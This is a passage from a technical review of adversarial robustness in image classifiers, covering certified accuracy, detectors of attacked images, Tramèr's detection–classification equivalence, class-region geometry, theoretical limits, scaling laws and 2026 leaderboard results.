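| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | Interval bounds | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.14 (36/255) | Lipschitz | 57.0% | 41.2% |
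| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | Smoothing | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | L2, 3 | Smoothing | 68% | 29% |

The budgets are not comparable across norms. An L2 budget of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about two thirds of one colour step. The usual L-infinity budget lets every value change by up to eight steps. At that budget, the best certified accuracy is far below the 75.28% that the most robust uncertified model reaches under attack.

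Every method loses some accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier has 99.5% accuracy, so the loss ranges from about 7 percentage points for the smallest L2 budget to about 45 for the usual L-infinity budget. On ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives an accuracy of 88.6% for BEiT-large, an unsmoothed network related to the one that Hedayatnia and colleagues used. By this rough comparison, smoothing loses about 10 points at the smaller budgets and 20 at the larger ones, and the Lipschitz network, with 57.0% accuracy, loses over 30.

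Smoothing has improved a good deal on ImageNet since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a budget of 0.5 and 12% at a budget of 3. But the recent figures come from only 100 test pictures, so chance could easily move them by five percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the smoothing results come from a fairly small classifier, and the method can probably do better. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) used the diffusion model itself as the classifier and beat the previous best by 5.6 percentage points at a budget of 0.25 and 6.1 at 0.5.

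### Flagging unusual activations

A system doesn't have to classify every picture correctly if it can recognise and reject attacked ones. Many detectors look for activations that differ from those that ordinary pictures produce.

One well-known detector, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from an average relative to the usual spread in that direction. For each layer, the researchers calculate the average activation μ_c of every class c and one covariance table Σ for all classes. The squared distance of an activation h from a class is

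(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

If ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a shift of 5 from the average gives a squared distance of 0.25 in the first direction and 25 in the second. The detector can therefore notice a short shift if ordinary activations hardly vary in that direction. It works in four steps:

1. At each layer, find the class with the smallest distance.
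2. Change the picture very slightly, using the signs of the gradient, to reduce that distance. This makes ordinary and unusual pictures easier to tell apart.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest class again.
4. Combine the distances from all the layers into one score, using a small trained classifier.

The method assumes that each class's activations follow a bell-shaped distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes some support for this assumption, because assigning each picture to the nearest class by this distance works about as well as using the network's own probabilities.

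Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead look at how an activation's neighbours are spaced. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance from a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 4, or 2², and in a solid block by 8, or 2³. The exponent is the local intrinsic dimensionality. With distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, the usual estimate is

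−1 / ( average of log(rᵢ / r_k) )

For four neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the estimated number of dimensions around an activation is about 1.7, and for distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 it is about 10.5. The idea is that ordinary activations lie near a surface with few dimensions, and an attack pushes them off it into a region where the estimate is higher. A small classifier then uses the estimates from all the layers to decide whether someone has altered the picture.

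Both detectors appeared to work very well. Tramèr later calculated that the first reported results are equivalent to an accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 for the Mahalanobis detector, with an L-infinity budget of 20/255, and at least 99% on MNIST for local intrinsic dimensionality, with an L2 budget of 4.2. Later in 2018, Lu, Chen and Yu concluded in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that the measure has only a limited ability to characterise adversarial examples. Many such detectors have since failed against attackers who took them into account.

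### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt such results. A detector is robust for a picture at distance ε if it accepts the original and classifies it correctly, and rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an input.

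The classifier first runs the detector on the input picture. If the detector accepts it, the classifier uses the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches for any picture within ε/2 of the input that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved the original by at most ε/2. The search always finds a picture, because the original is within ε/2 of the attacked one and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds is within ε/2 of the attacked one, and so within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original. The detector gives the correct label to every picture it accepts within that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

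The construction is too slow to use in practice because it may have to search a region with thousands of dimensions. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so researchers can compare a detector's reported accuracy at ε with that of the best known classifiers at ε/2.

Detection papers often report only how many attacks a detector misses and how many ordinary pictures it rejects by mistake. Tramèr converts these into a robust accuracy of at least

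1 − (missed attacks + false alarms + ordinary classification errors)

For a 2021 CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, this is 100% − 19% − 20% − 5% = 56%, with an L2 budget of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.

Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The Mahalanobis detector implied 81% accuracy under attack at a budget of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality implied 99%, compared with 72% for the best classifier. The 81% would still be a record, since the best uncertified CIFAR-10 model now reaches 75.28% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Another MNIST result, also from Raghuram and colleagues, used a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an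 attacker could often replace one digit with another.

The reported rates could still be right despite the theorem, because a very slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr thinks this unlikely. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures, which suggests that robust classifiers lack data, not computing power. A simpler explanation for the high rates is that most of the teams tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks. A high detection rate on such a set is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who can choose other attacks.

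The theorem applies to any measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual ways of measuring an adversarial patch don't have this property, so the theorem doesn't cover patches like those used against the robot-control models.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every picture that has a differently classified picture within ε/2. Searching for such a picture is slow, so the detector can instead use a certificate and reject every picture it can't certify. This lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the detector also rejects the ones it can't certify.

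Certified results, which don't depend on the choice of attack, fit this equivalence closely. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

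## Class regions that nearly fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues studied all the images a network would assign to a class, including images no camera would produce, whereas attacks and certificates examine the surroundings of one image at a time. They argue that adversarial examples exist because each class spreads through almost the whole space of images, so every image is close to some part of every other class.

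Their object of study is the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class c:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here x is any list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. This set is called the network's perceptual manifold for class c, or simply its class region.

### Sampling a class region from noise

Nobody can list the contents of such a region, so the researchers sampled it:

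1. Start from a picture of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Use the gradient to change the pixels so that the probability of class c rises, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

They applied two measures of dimension to the samples. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

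participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Four equal variances give 4. Variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.06, because nearly all the variation is along one direction.

The other measure estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d). In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first for about 15% of the samples, and in 500 dimensions this almost never happens. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the figures for networks are lower bounds.

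| Network | Numbers per picture | Participation ratio, class region | Participation ratio, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour method gave a dimension of at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network's class regions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. For full-size CLIP, it gave at least 3,450, compared with about 45.

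CLIP has no fixed classes, so its region for a written description contains the images whose activations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the description's. The region for a string of random letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like noise. But the threshold is oddly high, since a real photograph of a cat typically scores only about 0.3 against a simple description, and noise scores about 0.25. The region therefore leaves out most of the pictures that CLIP would correctly match to the description.

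### The ellipsoid model

A region that extends in more directions leaves a random picture fewer directions in which to miss it. To put numbers on this, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the class region with an ellipsoid that has d axes and a random centre, in a space of D dimensions. In each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the squared gap between a random picture and the centre is 1/6 on average. The remaining directions add something only if the picture lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface. This gives

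expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the half-axes. The researchers drew the half-axes evenly from between 6 and 30, so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the volume they estimated for the ordinary network's region. R is then about 19.3.

For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the formula gives 509, close to the quoted figure of about 500. For d = 3,072, it gives 11, but the quoted figure is about 50. The 50 comes from a simulation and is more accurate, since an exact calculation for this ellipsoid gives 52. The formula gives too low a value because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball, whereas a random image lies outside the ellipsoid mainly along its short axes.

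These distances are squared. The unsquared distance falls from about 22.6, the typical distance between two random pictures, to about 7.2. The usual limit of 8/255 allows a length of only 1.7, so even the ellipsoid that extends in every direction is about four times as far away as a standard attack can reach. The model supports the direction of the argument but doesn't explain why attacks this small succeed.

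### Eighteen networks compared

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension, and those regions should lie further from an image of random noise. Salvatore and colleagues found that both predictions held for 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The average squared distance from noise to the class region rose from near zero for the networks whose regions had the highest dimensions to about 600 for those whose regions had the lowest. Starting from real images instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances and a similar ordering of the networks. ImageNet results followed the same trend.

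The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour-based dimension of at least 150, far above the figures for photographs. The directions along which their samples varied matched those of real pictures barely better than chance. Most samples still looked like noise, except for some from the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, for instance, people could recognise samples of horses, dogs and deer, whose regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

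### A cause or a symptom

Strictly speaking, every one of these regions has 3,072 dimensions, even those of robust networks. The probability changes continuously with the pixels, so a network that is 95% confident about a picture is also at least 90% confident about all pictures close enough to it, in any direction. The human region also has 3,072 dimensions, because people still see a cat after a little noise in any direction. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, and real photographs of cats are only a small part of the images people would call a cat. Some of the gap between 3,060 and 10 therefore comes from comparing a network's whole region with a narrow selection from the human one.

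The sampling method is a more serious problem. Every sample begins as noise, and the search stops as soon as the network classifies the picture confidently. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to do so, which leaves the sample almost pure noise. A million pictures of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. For ordinary networks, the researchers used up to a million samples and found about 3,060 and over 130,000, which is nearly what the starting noise alone would give.

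In a robust network the search has to go further, so samples from different starting points have more chance to become alike. Low robustness could therefore produce both the high dimension and the short distance, rather than result from them. Comparing the 18 networks can't show which is the cause, because they also differ in training data, size and method. A direct test would train a network to have smaller class regions, which was not done for any of the 18, and then measure its robust accuracy under a strong attack.

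Dimension alone also doesn't determine distance. A ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions is full-dimensional, but its squared distance from a random picture is about 468, nearly as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. The experiments do establish that, for any class, almost any picture of noise lies very near an image that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class. This result is striking, but it describes distance rather than dimension.

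### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Other researchers have asked whether high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks on the two-sphere task that Jacobsen and colleagues later adapted, also in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

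They proved that if a classifier is correct on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from randomized smoothing. In 500 dimensions, any single coordinate of a random point is typically only about 0.045 from zero. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere begins at a height of 0.104, so most points are roughly that far from it. No other arrangement of the same amount of error keeps the errors further away on average. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

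The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. A simpler network with a suitable design learned the task perfectly when given unlimited training points, and it had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, it still made no errors in random tests, but its boundary was wrong along most of its axes.

Attacks on this task succeed even among points that belong to the data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) instead emphasises the danger from points outside the data. If real pictures lie on a surface with few dimensions, a classifier can be correct everywhere on the surface and wrong just beside it, and a great many directions lead off the surface. Salvatore and colleagues' noise pictures lie far from any such surface.

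### How spread out real pictures are

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors by assuming that each class is spread widely through the cube of possible images. Let U be the highest density of a class, compared with an even spread over the cube. If the network assigns at most half of the cube to that class, a random picture from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

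1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This version of the formula comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrected a slip in the original. If pictures were spread evenly, U would be 1, and over 99% of them would have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. For comparison, the diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-10 pictures is about 55.

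Real classes are far less spread out than this. If the images in a class used only half of each pixel's range, U would be at least 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing at small distances. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that classes occupy in collections of seed images, food images, and images from ten AI generators, and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. At the distances where attacks succeed, the formula gave probabilities below zero.

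Higher resolution alone doesn't necessarily make a classifier easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by repeating each pixel in a block. They proved that doubling the width this way doubles the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the change stays the same relative to the size of the picture. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to training. CIFAR-10 networks were also far easier to fool than networks for digit images of nearly the same size. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 pictures.

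Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues saw the effect of resolution in photographs as well. They trained 192 networks on the same pictures at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. As the width increased, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of pictures fell by a factor of about 6 for food and over 20 for AI-generated images. The total length of the change still grew, by a factor of about 2.6 for food, while the picture became 6.25 times as wide. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the pictures or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives some support to the second possibility, because it proves that adversarial examples exist for various convolutional networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data.

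### Accuracy against robustness

Another possible limit is that a classifier can become robust only by making more errors on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this trade-off exists in a simple setting.

Suppose, for example, that the class is +1 or −1. One number in the input has the same sign as the class 90% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Each of a hundred others equals 0.3 times the class plus noise with a variance of 1. A classifier that uses the sign of their sum is right 99.9% of the time. If the attacker shifts each of them by 0.6, the signs of their averages reverse, and this classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 90% of the time with or without an attack.

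The proof doesn't show that accuracy and robustness conflict for photographs. If pictures of different classes always lie more than twice the budget apart, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, even if nobody can train it. Bunzel also cites Pang and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a proper definition of robustness could reconcile the two goals, and others who tried to reduce the conflict through better training.

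The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unaltered pictures rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, but the best ordinary model reaches 91.0%. Robust models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Only two of 184 robust models beat their ordinary counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. These comparisons measure how much accuracy is lost with current training methods, but they don't establish how much would be lost with the best possible training.

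### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke derived a limit on network size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a model with p adjustable parameters fits n training points in d dimensions, and fits them so closely that it reproduces part of the random noise in their labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant L must then satisfy

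L ≥ √( n d / p )

The argument has three steps:

1. In many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value on nearly all random inputs. This assumption about the data is called isoperimetry.
2. Such a function can match random label noise only by luck. For one fixed function, the probability of a noticeable match is roughly exp(−n d / L²).
3. A model with p parameters offers about exp(p) different functions to choose from. One of them is likely to match only if p is at least about n d / L².

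A model with as many parameters as training points can fit those points, but its Lipschitz constant L must be at least √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55. Keeping L near 1 takes d times as many parameters, or about 150 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

These figures are only a guide to how the requirement grows. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the bound with its constants, which include a factor of 1/512, so the guaranteed value of L for a real network is tiny. The paper also extends the law to models with several outputs and to data points that depend on one another, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the data. These results all apply to models that fit noise in the labels, like the network that Nakkiran made fragile by training it on wrong labels.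 The bound doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise, and a large network isn't automatically smooth.

### Scaling laws and a plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues measured what size buys in practice. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures from seven image generators of differing quality. For perfect pictures, one of their fitted laws has the form

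loss under attack = A / N^α + B / M^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, M is the number of training pictures and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters and pictures shrink the first two terms, but E remains. Poorer pictures raise E as well as the second term.

With good pictures, the best use of extra computation is to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. Earlier teams had made their networks too large. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as the previous record holder to train a network less than a third as large, and it scored about 1 percentage point higher.

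With perfect pictures and unlimited size, the laws predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance, which the team also puts at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. Their best network used a little over 10²¹. The forecast therefore extends a curve fitted to one family of networks and one training method across nearly nine powers of ten, and a better method would have a different curve. But the plateau may simply be due to the roughly one in ten attacked pictures that no longer fit their label.

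### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 result depends on the attack. MeanSparse, which removes small deviations of a trained network's activations from their average, leads under AutoAttack. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 73.71% to 75.28%. But RobustBench also lists an attack adapted to MeanSparse that lowers the figure to 73.10%, so the unmodified network is the most robust one known. The order also reverses on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the unmodified network's 42.66%. Removing these small deviations evidently made the network harder for AutoAttack to fool without making it more robust.

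| Pictures and budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Best robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | strongest known attack |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | strongest known attack |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack |

MeanSparse also holds the two records in the table that were measured only with AutoAttack, so a tailored attack might lower those too. The newest models on the leaderboard are from 2024, according to Bunzel. Certified accuracy is much lower at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

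Models that combine images with language are not more robust by default. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested CLIP's image network, left unchanged, with a small classifier on top. On images 64 pixels wide and without any defence, smaller changes fooled it than fooled the other three designs, in all three image collections. For food pictures, a typical change of about half a colour step per value was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Adversarial training raised this to only about 0.65 of a step, compared with 4.5 steps for a ResNet-50, presumably because CLIP's own weights stayed fixed. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues' 2026 attacks on commercial models also suggest that such models are not robust by default. Neither study gives a robust accuracy that fits into the table.

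### Small changes that also sway people

Adversarial changes can sometimes fool people, although researchers who judge networks against human vision usually assume that people are unaffected. Bartoldson and colleagues review several experiments in which people were fooled. In 2018 Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues fooled people with changes made against ordinary networks, but only when people had limited time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that adversarial changes can influence people. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) fooled people more easily with changes made against networks that had already gone through adversarial training, and in those cases extra time did not always help.

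When human raters classified the pictures that had fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, their accuracy was on average 25% lower for the attacked versions than for the originals, and at least 21% lower for every rater. The figure of about 90% for human performance is based on the assumption that people would correctly classify all the other attacked pictures.

The human accuracy figure also comes from attacks aimed at a network, because nobody can compute a person's gradients. Such attacks usually do less damage to a different network, and people may be protected in the same way. The figure is therefore more comparable to a network's accuracy under attacks made for another network than to its robust accuracy. Nobody knows how far people's accuracy would fall under the worst change within the budget.
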